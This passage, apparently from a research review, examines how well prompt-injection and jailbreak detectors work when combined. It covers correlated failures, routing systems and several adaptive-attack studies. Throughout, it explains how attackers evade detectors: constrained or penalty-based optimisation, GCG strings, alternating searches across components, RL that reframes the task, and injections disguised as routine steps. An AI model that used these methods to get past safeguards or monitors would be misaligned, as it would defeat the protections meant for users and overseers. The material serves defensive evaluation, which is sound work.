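Within one kind of attack, detectors can fail almost independently. In a test of five detectors on 31 malicious emails and messages, PromptArmor caught 17, DataSentinel caught 12, and the other three caught none. Together they caught 22, so PromptArmor and DataSentinel had 7 catches in common, close to the 6.6 expected if they were independent. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with the idea that detectors fail together mainly because some attacks are harder to detect than others.

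The majority vote did badly because two of the five detectors caught nothing. A majority therefore required all three of the others to agree.

By Liu and colleagues' figures, combining Prompt Guard 2, a small encoder, with the LLM-based PromptArmor under the any-flag rule would have caught 23 more attacks than PromptArmor alone, 17 of them captions without explicit instructions. It would also have raised 11 more false alarms. The five detectors raised 46 false alarms in total, each on a different text. With so few false alarms, about this little overlap would be expected if the detectors failed independently, so it is not evidence that they are unusually different.

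Detection depended more on the input a detector received than on the model it used. GPT-4o caught 0.9% of the pop-up attacks from their text and 75.5% from screenshots of the pages. Text worked better against another attack, which put explicit instructions in a hidden page element. GPT-4o caught 92% of those from the text and 78% from the screenshots.

Liu and colleagues also rewrote by hand the attacks in one group of forum posts and issue reports to remove explicit instructions, and PromptArmor's recall fell from 70% to 36%. They did not test the ensembles on the rewritten attacks, so the benchmark measures overlap only on attacks written without regard to these detectors.

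### Error maps and routing

*Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a wider range of detectors on 255 attacks and 195 harmless texts, and shows which texts each one got wrong. The table gives each detector's miss rate by kind of attack. AlignSentinel is a classifier that reads the attention patterns of an LLM.

| Detector | Hidden in complex documents (146) | Tool misuse (42) | Data theft (41) | Direct override (26) | Harmless texts flagged |
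|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 65.1% | 52.4% | 70.7% | 76.9% | 26.7% |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 34.9% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 3.8% | 44.1% |
| DeBERTa | 36.3% | 0% | 9.8% | 7.7% | 32.8% |
| DistilBERT | 58.9% | 31.0% | 24.4% | 7.7% | 24.1% |
| AlignSentinel | 59.6% | 21.4% | 29.3% | 19.2% | 19.5% |
| PIGuard | 9.6% | 11.9% | 14.6% | 0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 21.4% | 2.4% | 0% | 2.1% |
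| GPT-5.1 | 18.5% | 23.8% | 14.6% | 0% | 7.2% |

The logistic regression on sentence embeddings, two fine-tuned encoders (DeBERTa and DistilBERT) and two detectors based on an LLM's internal states (AlignSentinel and InstructDetector) learned from the same collection of attacks, and all five did worst on attacks hidden in complex documents. InstructDetector, which probes the LLM's hidden states, missed 74% of them. Zhang and colleagues describe the collection as mostly short texts with a simple structure, so shared training data is a plausible reason for the shared weakness. It may not be the whole reason, because the researchers deliberately made this category difficult. PIGuard, which learned from other data, missed few of these attacks, but it also flagged most of the harmless texts.

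The two GPT judges shared a different weakness. Both did worst on tool misuse, where DeBERTa missed nothing. Adding up the lower of two detectors' miss counts in each category gives Littlewood and Strigini's upper bound on the attacks that both miss. By this bound, at most 21 of the 255 attacks get past both GPT-4o and DeBERTa, while GPT-4o alone misses 30. For DeBERTa and the logistic regression, the bound is 56, only slightly below the 59 that DeBERTa misses alone. Adding DeBERTa to GPT-4o under the any-flag rule would cause many false alarms, though, since DeBERTa alone flagged a third of the harmless texts.

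Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of eight detectors misclassified each text. The counts ranged from zero to eight. Most texts were misclassified by one to three detectors, and the few misclassified by six or more were mostly attacks in complex documents.

A majority vote of the seven detectors in this group other than GPT-4o missed 25.1% of attacks and flagged 28.2% of harmless texts. DeBERTa alone missed fewer attacks, 23.1%, but raised somewhat more false alarms. The vote did not clearly outperform DeBERTa, which suggests that the seven detectors' errors overlap. Five of the seven were trained on the same data, and three of those five were classifiers that used the same embeddings.

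Zhang and colleagues' proposed system, SCOUT, chooses detectors for each text instead of counting every detector's vote. It finds past examples with a similar structure, and a small LLM uses them to predict which detectors will be right about the new text. Those detectors then vote. If the vote is close and the small LLM predicts that GPT-4o will be right, SCOUT sends the text to GPT-4o.

| System | Attacks missed (of 255) | Harmless texts flagged (of 195) |
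|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on every text | 30 | 4 |
| Detectors vote, GPT-4o decides close cases | 23 | 13 |
| SCOUT | 16 | 14 |

Half of the reduction in misses came from combining the detectors with GPT-4o, and half from predicting which detectors to trust. The numbers are small, and they probably overstate SCOUT's performance somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues chose its main threshold from results on these same 450 texts. The small model's predictions about the cheaper detectors were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a simple nearest-neighbour method.

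The best detector also changed between benchmarks. On BIPIA, DeBERTa was more accurate than GPT-5.1 (93.2% vs. 87.3%), probably in part because DeBERTa's training data included other BIPIA texts. On IHEval, where instructions at different levels of authority conflict, most of the small detectors were near chance. Detectors that make complementary errors on one set of attacks could therefore fail to do so on another.

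Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who targets the router. Such an attacker could try to make the small model rely on a detector that is about to fail. The small model reads the suspicious text, so it may be open to injection too.

### Failures that appear only on unusual inputs

Image forensics provides a more direct comparison of detectors that share an architecture. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, combined three detectors of AI-generated images. One of them, AIDE, came in three versions with the same architecture but different training data, so the system had five scores in all. Singh and colleagues report that the least diverse pair of scores came from two versions of AIDE. The versions were far from identical, with AUROCs of 0.882, 0.921 and 0.996 on 2,000 photographs and generated images of faces. (These figures may partly reflect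 a shortcut, because the real and generated images had different JPEG settings.)

Every detector returned a score for all 2,080 images in the two test sets. Singh and colleagues also built 14 awkward files, including an image of a single pixel and a strip three pixels high. All three versions of AIDE returned no score for these two files because they share the same first step, which selects patches of the image. A fourth detector also returned no score for the single pixel. The remaining detector gave a probability of 0.019 that the image was AI-generated, but the program that combines the scores reported 0.9985. The program had never been trained on missing scores and treated them as strong evidence that the image was AI-generated. Under a rule requiring scores from at least two architectures, it would have given no verdict.

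The ordinary test sets did not reveal this shared failure. Text detectors that share a tokeniser, a Unicode clean-up step or a length limit could have the same problem. They might often disagree on a benchmark and still fail together on an input that exploits what they share, and an attacker would look for such an input.

### Seven safeguards and an attacker who adapts

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured overlap under attack. They protected two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B, with seven safeguards.

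| Safeguard | How it works | Separate from the protected model? |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Flags text that the protected model finds improbable, window by window | No |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Measures surface features of the text without any model | Yes |
| Guard model | An LLM with eight billion parameters judges the prompt and the reply | Only when judging the prompt |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads the protected model's internal states | No |
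| Early-layer probe | Reads the protected model's internal states | No |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds a system prompt that encourages refusals | No |
| Perturbation aggregator | Changes characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority of the replies | No |

So only one of the seven, the token-anomaly statistic, is a separate, non-LLM detector, and the attacks are single-message jailbreaks, not injections. The study is therefore more useful for its method and for what it shows about stacks in general than as an estimate of how often two encoder classifiers would miss the same injection.

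The attacker tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviours listed in the benchmark JailbreakBench. A genetic search placed framing sentences before each request, kept the combinations that made the model most likely to start complying, and recombined them over 30 generations. The attacker knew which safeguard was in place and evaluated it during the search. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search separately against each safeguard and against the unprotected model, repeating each search three times with different random seeds. They set the likelihood filter, the statistic and both probes to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions.

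They then repeated the experiment with a second kind of attack, in which an LLM reads the protected model's reply and rewrites its own prompt. This attack had a much smaller budget, a median of 24 candidate prompts per behaviour compared with 720 for the genetic search. These are the main results on Vicuna:

| Safeguard | Success of genetic search | Success of LLM rewriting | Harmless prompts refused |
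|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Five of the seven safeguards made no detectable difference against the genetic search. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt with a fixed gibberish suffix, and the middle-layer probe blocked 89% of the plainly worded requests, but neither blocked any of the fluent prompts that the search built against it.

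### Why correlated failures may not come from the safeguards

For each pair of safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed computed the correlation between the behaviours the genetic search reached despite one safeguard and those it reached despite the other. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Taken alone, these figures suggest that these safeguards have much the same weaknesses.

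But two runs of the same search against the model with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.620. The search tends to succeed on the same behaviours each time, because some are easier to elicit than others. Only five of the 15 pairs were above this baseline, the highest by 0.026. The three estimates of the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so the experiment could not distinguish any pair's correlation from that of two attacks on an unprotected model.

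Alotaibi and Ahmed separated the effect of difficulty in two ways. When they held constant how often each behaviour succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. They also fitted a model in which

logit P(safeguard *d* fails on behaviour *i*) = α_d + u_i

Here logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), α_d measures how weak the safeguard is, and u_i measures how easy the behaviour is to elicit. In this model, safeguards fail independently once the behaviour is fixed, so all correlation comes from u_i. The model predicts an average correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the 0.585 observed. This is Eckhardt and Lee's explanation applied to real data, except that most of the difficulty lies in the behaviour and the protected model rather than in the detectors' task.

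The two probes were the pair most likely to share weaknesses, because they read the same model and were trained on the same data. They had the highest correlation of any pair, but the margin was too small to mean much. Their training data may also explain some of the correlation. The early-layer probe separated two collections of harmless text with an AUROC of 0.866, but separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of only 0.643, so it had mostly learned to recognise topics or sources.

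The pairs that include the guard model had correlations of 0.014 to 0.110, but these low values do not mean the failures are independent. The guard failed so rarely that its correlation with the likelihood filter could not exceed about 0.11. The pair reached that maximum, so the search also got past the filter on every behaviour where it got past the guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method works only for safeguards that fail fairly often, and leave measuring strong ones as an open problem.

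An LLM graded whether each attack had succeeded, and its grades differed on 4.7% of repeated calls. One of the researchers therefore labelled 618 replies by hand, most of them difficult cases. With those labels, the baseline fell to 0.594 and no pair without the guard exceeded it, so grading errors do not explain the result.

### The same prompts for every safeguard

To measure whether the safeguards fail together, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from one round of the experiment, 100 from each of the eight searches, and tested every safeguard on all of them. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of the prompts, so their correlation with each other was exactly 1, as was their correlation with having no safeguard. The statistic blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe blocked 30 and the guard blocked 786.

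Two detectors can therefore correlate perfectly just because their thresholds are too high for the attacks in the test. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend scoring the unprotected model on the same prompts, which exposes the problem. The transfer results call for the same caution. Prompts built against one weak safeguard also got past the others, but the searches had little to adapt to, and prompts built against a given safeguard did only about two percentage points better against it than prompts from the other searches.

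### Attacking the assembled stack

The genetic search got past the full stack on 2.3% of attempts, compared with 3% for the guard alone. The difference is too small to show whether the other six safeguards helped. Without the guard, the search got past those six on 57.3% of attempts, compared with 64.7% for the best of them alone, the aggregator, so combining them helped a little.

An operator who had only tested the six safeguards separately might estimate how often they all fail together by counting the behaviours that the search reached past every one of them. That estimate is 47.3%, which is ten points too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested four pairs in the same way, and each estimate was 7 to 9 points too low. None of the pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

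They attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but randomness in the search probably explains much of it. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of behaviours, with a correlation of 0.620, so by the formula for joint misses both succeed on about 67%. If the two runs were treated as tests of two different safeguards, the predicted success rate against the pair would be 67%, seven points below the actual 74%, even though there are no safeguards to interact. The likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic, which blocked almost nothing, show nearly the same pattern, with a prediction of 65% and a result of 72%. The practical advice still holds, because combining the results of separate attacks makes a stack look stronger than it is.

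The evidence for interactions is better on harmless prompts, because those tests don't involve a search and the randomness it adds. When tested one at a time, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard refused alone. On another 400 harmless prompts, chosen to provoke needless refusals, the safeguards refused 90% between them when tested separately, and the stack refused 99.5%. The extra refusals probably occur because the refusal-priming prompt and the aggregator both change how the model answers, and the two together have an effect that neither has alone. Detectors that only accept or block the original text can't interact in this way.

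### How the attack and the protected model change the result

The guard model was the only strong safeguard against the genetic search, which got past it on 3% of attempts, but LLM rewriting got past it on 19%. Rewriting had about a thirtieth of the budget and did worse against every other safeguard, so extra effort can't explain its success against the guard. 55 attempts beat the guard only with rewriting, and 6 only with the genetic search. The genetic search leaves the harmful request in place and adds framing around it, which the guard recognises as a jailbreak, while rewriting can make the request itself look harmless. This fits the idea that rewording removes evidence that a detector depends on.

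The result for pairs stayed the same. The baseline correlation for the rewriting attack was 0.296, and only one pair without the guard exceeded it, by 0.030. Difficulty explained 48% of the overlap instead of 71%.

On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the genetic search succeeded only about 15% of the time without any safeguard. With so few successes, the three estimates of the baseline ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, too widely for a useful comparison. The first two runs alone gave the highest estimate, and no pair exceeded it, so the result would have seemed clear without the third run.

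On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but its failures had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. It mostly blocked prompts that Llama 2 would have refused anyway, so its high block rate is a poor measure of how much protection it adds.

The token-anomaly statistic, which had almost no effect on Vicuna, blocked 295 of the 800 prompts on Llama 2. Its correlation with the unprotected model was only 0.520, which indicates that it stopped attacks that would otherwise have worked. This is the study's only evidence that a separate, non-LLM detector can add protection to such a stack. But the statistic blocked none of the 100 prompts that the search had optimised against it.

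## Attackers who optimise against the detector

When an attacker keeps revising a text until it passes the detector, as the genetic search did against the token-anomaly statistic, the chance of success depends on whether a suitable text exists and how much work it takes to find one.

### Evasion as a constrained search

The attacker looks for a text *x* that makes the protected model carry out the attacker's task and that scores below the detector's threshold:

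minimise L_task(x), subject to s(x) < τ

Here s(x) is the detector's score, τ is the threshold, and L_task(x) is the negative log of the probability that the model begins the attacker's task after reading x. The attacker can change only the text they control, such as an email or a product review.

A hard limit gives a search algorithm little guidance, because a text just above the threshold fails in the same way as one far above it. Attackers therefore usually turn the limit into a penalty. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, write the combined objective as

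L(x) = (1 − λ) L_task(x) + λ L_detect(x)

L_detect(x) gets smaller as the detector rates the text as more likely to be harmless. One example is −log(1 − s(x)). The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much evasion counts relative to the task.

Suppose an attacker has four wordings of one injection, and every detector has a threshold of 0.5:

| Wording | Chance that the model obeys | Score from detector 1 | Score from detector 2 |
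|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt command | 82% | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Polite request | 50% | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Routine-looking note | 37% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Faint hint | 5% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With only detector 1 in place and λ = 0.1, the blunt command has the lowest loss, but the detector catches it. At λ = 0.9, the faint hint has the lowest loss and evades the detector, but the model nearly always ignores it. At λ = 0.5, the polite request has the lowest loss, evades the detector and works half the time. A real attacker would try several values of λ.

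Zhang and colleagues optimised attacks against their own jailbreak detector, which follows a prompt's internal representation from layer to layer. In one version of the attack, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the detection rate from 80% to 29%, but it also cut the jailbreak's success rate from 62% to 21%. The share of attacks that both evaded the detector and jailbroke the model rose only from 12% to 15%. They calculated that share by multiplying the evasion and success rates, which assumes that the two outcomes are independent. The other two versions showed no such steady trade-off. Attacks of this kind were much more effective against four older detectors, where they evaded the detector and jailbroke the model 60% of the time on average on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna. All five detectors read the protected model's internals, so none is a separate detector.

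### Why another detector does not multiply the miss rates

Each further detector adds a term to the objective. With *m* detectors and weights that sum to 1, it becomes

L(x) = λ₀ L_task(x) + λ₁ L₁(x) + … + λₘ Lₘ(x)

In the example, detector 2 catches the polite request. With equal weights, the routine-looking note now has the lowest loss, 0.73, compared with about 1.2 each for the polite request and the blunt command. The note gets past both detectors, but adding detector 2 still lowers the attacker's success rate by about a quarter, from 50% to 37%. If nobody could think of the note, the attacker would have only the faint hint left.

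A joint miss rate is the share of a fixed collection of injections that gets past both detectors, but an attacker who optimises against them needs only one text that does. If each of two detectors independently passes one in ten rewordings of an injection, an attacker who sends rewordings at random needs ten tries on average to get past one detector and a hundred to get past both. An attacker who sees each detector's verdict can spend about ten tries finding an edit that gets past one detector, keep that edit, and spend about ten more on the other. The tries then add up to about 20 instead of multiplying to 100.

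This shortcut works only if the second edit doesn't undo the first. A gibberish string that lowers a classifier's score raises the text's perplexity, which makes a perplexity filter more likely to catch it. Removing the explicit command from an injection makes it harder to detect, but may also leave the protected model with nothing to obey. Similarly, in Jain and colleagues' low-perplexity attack, the strings that passed the windowed filter lost most of their effect on the model. Such conflicts make the attacker's search harder, and if no text satisfies every constraint, further searching is useless. The defender can't easily tell whether such a text exists, since a failed attack may only mean that the search was too short.

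*STACK* (2025) describes an attack on safeguard pipelines that splits the search in this way. One search is for a wording that overcomes the generative model's own refusals. The other is for a string that makes the classifiers accept the text, and each candidate is scored on 16 requests at once so that the chosen string works on many of them. The paper introduces this staged attack after its best ordinary attack failed against one of the classifiers, a prompted LLM. Splitting the search is presumably easier when the attacker can tell which component blocked a text.

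### Gradients through an encoder classifier

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of a separate encoder against a fully informed attacker. They used GCG to build a string of tokens to add to each of 100 injections from the InjecAgent benchmark. The string had to make the agent call the attacker's tool and also make Protect AI's DeBERTa classifier label the tool result harmless.

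The agent and the classifier have different tokenisers, so the attacker can't compute one gradient for both. Zhan and colleagues instead alternated, improving the string against the agent in one step and against the classifier in the next. The classifier's detection rate fell from 61% to 1% with an agent based on Vicuna-7B, and to 10% with one based on Llama 3 8B. More than half of the attacks succeeded on both agents.

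The string defeated the detector and also made the Llama 3 agent more likely to follow the injected instructions. Without any defence or added string, the same injections hijacked that agent only 9% of the time, so much of the attack's success there came from the second effect. The attacker also had the weights of both models, which is realistic for the classifier but not for most commercial agents.

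### Attacks that need no gradients

An attacker without the detector's weights can still try a text, see the result and revise it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used this method against twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Against most of the twelve, the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

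The attacks on the study's four detectors came from a search run by an LLM. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro received a sample of earlier attempts, with the system's responses and scores, and wrote eight new candidates. The software ran these on the defended agent, a second LLM graded the results from 1 to 10, and the best and most varied candidates went back into the pool. The search stopped after 800 queries. The attacker also saw the detector's confidence score and verdict, which few real attackers would see.

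The scenarios came from AgentDojo, and the stock attack is AgentDojo's fixed template. An attack succeeds if the injection gets past the detector and the agent then carries out the attacker's task. The last three columns are for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Detector | Search success: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search success: GPT-5 Mini | Search success: Llama 3.3 70B | Median queries to first success | Success of stock attack | User tasks completed |
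|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 100% | 13 | 30% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 94% | 30 | 15% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 94% | 75% | 99% | 21 | 26% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 61% | 46 | 0% | 39% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 90% | 56% | 82% | 22 | 28% | 59% |

PIGuard is the clearest case of adaptation defeating a detector. It stopped every stock attack, but the search succeeded against it 71% of the time. The search succeeded 94% of the time against Prompt Guard, but this is weaker evidence about adaptation because Prompt Guard hardly stopped the stock attack either. That weakness fits its narrow definition of an attack as an explicit attempt to override instructions. Nasr and colleagues left out some tasks only when testing Protect AI's detector, which probably explains why attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded more often with that detector than with none.

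On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the detectors raised the median number of queries in the search from 13 to between 21 and 46, although these medians exclude scenarios where the search failed. Changing the protected model had a larger effect than adding any detector, since GPT-5 Mini needed 58 queries without one. PIGuard was the hardest detector to beat, but it cut the share of user tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would stay as resistant at a threshold with an acceptable false positive rate.

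Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's task as a routine step the assistant had to complete before answering the user. A legitimate workplace note may contain the same kind of sentence, so a text-only detector would have to flag many harmless notes to catch these injections.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and at least one person succeeded in every one. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The participants' collective success was therefore mostly due to how many there were, since many people working separately find what one person or one run of a program misses.

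They add that their attacks still work when several detectors are combined. But they evaluated each of the twelve defences separately and give no figures for combinations, so this claim has much less support than the results for single detectors.

### How DataSentinel failed

DataSentinel, the LLM that has to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under test, was one of the twelve. Its developers had trained it against simulated adaptive attacks and reported almost no misses, even against GCG.

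Nasr and colleagues attacked it with reinforcement learning. In each session, an attacking LLM had five tries at writing a text, and received the response and a score after each try. After each batch of 32 sessions, the training algorithm adjusted the LLM's weights to make the kinds of text that scored well more likely. The score combined the perplexity of the attacker's desired answer with 1.5 times the perplexity of the secret key, which corresponds to λ = 0.6 in the notation above.

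The attacker tried to make a model assigned to judge a text's sentiment check it for spam instead, or the reverse. All its early proposals failed, but partway through training it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them. By the end, it bypassed DataSentinel in every case, and the protected model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The successful text redefined the model's task so that one kind of judgement became a supporting step in the other, rather than telling the model to drop its task. There were therefore no abandoned instructions for the detector to pick up.

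DataSentinel follows instructions, so an attacker can try to change how it interprets them. The encoders in the same study don't follow instructions, but a different search found inputs that evaded them.

### An email contest with stacked defences

The LLMail-Inject contest, whose attacks earlier studies used as test data, provides better evidence on combinations. In the contest, 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send a message to an outside address (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025, *LLMail-Inject*). Contestants knew which defence they faced and how it worked. They could see which steps of each attempt had succeeded but not the model's replies, and there was no penalty for failed attempts.

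The organisers, mostly from Microsoft, used four defences one at a time and then all together. Prompt Shields, Microsoft's commercial text classifier, is the closest to a separate, non-LLM detector. TaskTracker is a probe that compares an LLM's activations before and after it reads the emails. The third defence asks an LLM to judge the emails, and the fourth, spotlighting, marks the emails so that the protected model can distinguish them from instructions. The success rates below are for GPT-4o-mini on the level where contestants had to steal a figure from another email. The right-hand column is an average over all levels and includes only teams that eventually succeeded.

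| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All four | 16.6% | – |

Teams succeeded against the stack about half as often as against its best single defence. If the four defences had stopped teams independently, the success rate would have been 0.600 × 0.529 × 0.440 × 0.318 = 4.4%, about a quarter of the observed rate. Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies here with teams in place of inputs, since a skilled team is more likely to beat every defence. Different teams may have attempted each setting, so the comparison is rough.

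The contest also gives some evidence that evading detection conflicts with achieving the attacker's goal. In the first phase, 4% of the about 180,000 undetected emails made the assistant call the email tool, compared with 19% of the 183,000 that a defence detected. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, but some of the gap may arise because contestants can submit half-hearted or experimental emails that neither trigger a detector nor work on the model.

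### Fixed emails and determined teams

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the detectors on all 25,323 first-phase emails that had triggered the tool. They report what each detector and each combination caught, so the formula for joint misses gives the correlation between their failures:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
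| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 39.6% and 23.9% | 9.5% | 11.0% | 0.07 |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 39.6% and 11.9% | 4.7% | 7.6% | 0.18 |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 and on Phi-4 | 23.9% and 11.9% | 2.8% | 7.3% | 0.32 |

The text classifier and the Phi-3 probe failed almost independently, while the failures of two probes of the same design, on two models from one family, overlapped much more. One would hope for this pattern from detectors that use different evidence, and the sample is far larger than in the benchmarks with a few hundred attacks.

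It probably makes the combinations look better than they are, though. Most contestants faced one defence at a time, and a team that tuned an email against the text classifier had no reason to make it evade TaskTracker as well. Such emails will tend to fail against whichever detector the team ignored. With the LLM judge included, the full combination caught 99.8% of the emails, yet one team in six beat it on the level shown above. The first figure is a share of emails and the second is a share of teams, which could keep trying after an email failed.

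In a second, five-week phase with stronger defences, no submission beat all of them together when GPT-4o-mini was the protected model. This is the best result for defenders in any of these studies. But the organisers had changed nearly everything at once, including the classifier, the probes, the judge's instructions and the system prompt, and had added a blocklist of earlier attacks and their paraphrases, so nobody can tell which change mattered. The text classifier was probably not the reason. Its original version caught 60.4% of the working attacks from the first phase but only 42.5% of those from the second, which suggests the attackers had moved further from the wording it detects.

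### Five probes on one model

The most complete defeat of several detectors at once was against similar detectors. Jahed and Alouani (2026), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections*, attacked TaskTracker-style probes on five layers of the same LLM. They summed the five detection losses with equal weights and used GCG to search for one string that would work on any injection. The search started with a single prompt and added another whenever the string fooled all the probes on at least 80% of the current set. It usually needed no more than 120 steps.

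On about 31,000 test prompts, a single string evaded all five probes 93.91% of the time on Phi-3 3.8B and 99.63% on Llama 3 8B. Before the attack, 0.17% of the injections had evaded all five on Llama 3.

These figures measure only evasion. The objective has no term for the attacker's task, so the search did nothing to preserve the injected instruction. In a sample of replies that Jahed and Alouani examined, Llama 3 behaved much as before, while Phi-3 often ignored the user and wrote about words that appeared in the string. Phi-3's replies may count as sabotage, but that is not the same as carrying out the attacker's task.

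Retraining the probes on examples with many such strings helped. The retrained probes caught between 80% and 99% of injections with new strings, even when all five had to agree, and the researchers found it very difficult to build a string against them directly. They tested this on Phi-3 only and give no success rate for the direct attack. Retraining also raised the share of clean prompts flagged under a majority vote from about 6% to 15%.

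The result is weak evidence about detectors outside the protected model. The five probes read successive stages of one computation, so an edit that changes an early layer carries through to the later ones, and one pass of backpropagation gives the attacker the gradients for all of them. All five are also logistic regressions trained on the same data. A keyword rule, an encoder classifier and a perplexity filter have none of this in common. An attacker would need a copy of each or some way to query it, and edits that get past one could trigger another. Zhan and colleagues got around one such difference, the tokeniser, for one classifier and one agent. None of these studies reports how often an optimised attack gets past two or three separate, non-LLM detectors together while still hijacking the model.

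### Repeated attempts and limits on retries

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Nasr and colleagues' contest gives some values of *p*. With Prompt Guard 2 in front of the agent, 1.3% of human submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini at medium reasoning effort, 8.9% against Grok 4 and 23.8% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

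| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 12% | 48% | 73% |
| 8.9% | 61% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 23.8% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These rates are crude. On five of the six models tested, people succeeded more often with Prompt Guard than without it, though a filter is very unlikely to make an injection more effective. Contestants earned prizes for the shortest working attack, so many probably resubmitted shorter versions of attacks that had already worked.

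The formula also assumes that all attackers are alike. If one attacker in ten succeeds on 13% of attempts and the rest never do, the average is still 1.3%, but after 100 attempts only 10% of the attackers have succeeded instead of 73%. The email contest suggests large differences between attackers. Against the text classifier, successful teams needed 89 submissions on average, with a standard deviation of 426. With a constant *p*, the mean and standard deviation would be almost equal. A skilled attacker also learns from failures, so their *p* rises over time.

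An operator can limit *k*, for example by suspending an account after several alarms. To keep the chance of any success below 5%, *p* must be below about 0.05% if the attacker has 100 attempts, but only below 0.5% if they have ten. A limit of ten would have stopped more than half of the successful searches against each of the four detectors in Nasr and colleagues' study, since the lowest median was 21 queries. But strict limits also catch innocent people. At a false positive rate of 1%, a customer who sends 500 harmless messages can expect five alarms.

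Retry limits work best when the attempts come from an account that the operator can identify, but an indirect injection can arrive from any number of email addresses or web pages. An attacker can also run millions of private tests on a downloaded copy of an open detector, so that the first text the operator sees already passes that detector. Retry limits therefore protect only the parts of a system that the attacker can't copy, usually a closed protected model or a private detector.

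### What detection is worth

Willison argues that a product that catches 95% of attacks gets a failing grade in security. The formula for repeated attempts supports this view. If the protected model obeys every injection the detector misses, an attacker facing a 5% miss rate has about an even chance of at least one success in 14 independent attempts. Optimising the text would usually be quicker.

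Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tested. They still call detectors "useful—but limited", because detectors are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that production text classifiers were the weakest of their defences and that stacking defences worked best.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Willison asks whether an operator can rely on a detector as a security boundary, and so let an agent with access to private data or money read hostile text. One successful attack is enough to cause harm in that setting, and the results against adaptive attackers show that no individual detector in these studies is reliable enough. Nasr and colleagues ask whether a detector reduces the number of successful attacks, most of which may come from people who copy a known prompt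 and move on.

A detector that stops unsophisticated attacks can also make the agent much less useful. In the AgentDojo tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard stopped the stock attack completely, but the agent completed little more than half as many user tasks as before. Prompt Guard left the agent almost as useful as before but cut the stock attack's success rate only from 30% to 26%. At the settings tested, none of the four detectors both stopped this unsophisticated attack and left the agent fit for its work. Other thresholds or other traffic could give a better balance, but an operator would have to measure that on their own data.

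## Building detectors to fail differently

Most stacks that researchers have tested combine detectors that happened to be available. A developer could instead give detectors different weaknesses by varying their training data, input format, or training loss. An operator can also keep attackers from knowing which detector they face. Most experiments on these methods used spam filters or image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about injection detectors.

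### Different training data

The easiest way to get a second detector is to repeat the training with a different random seed, but the gain is small. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of LLM judges, compared two judges trained from the same model with the same procedure but different seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24.

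Separate training sets should help more, but the result depends on how the developer divides the data. Splitting one pool at random leaves the same shortcuts in both halves, and both detectors can learn them. Splitting by source would keep contest attacks, for example, out of one detector's data, but each detector would then train on fewer kinds of attack.

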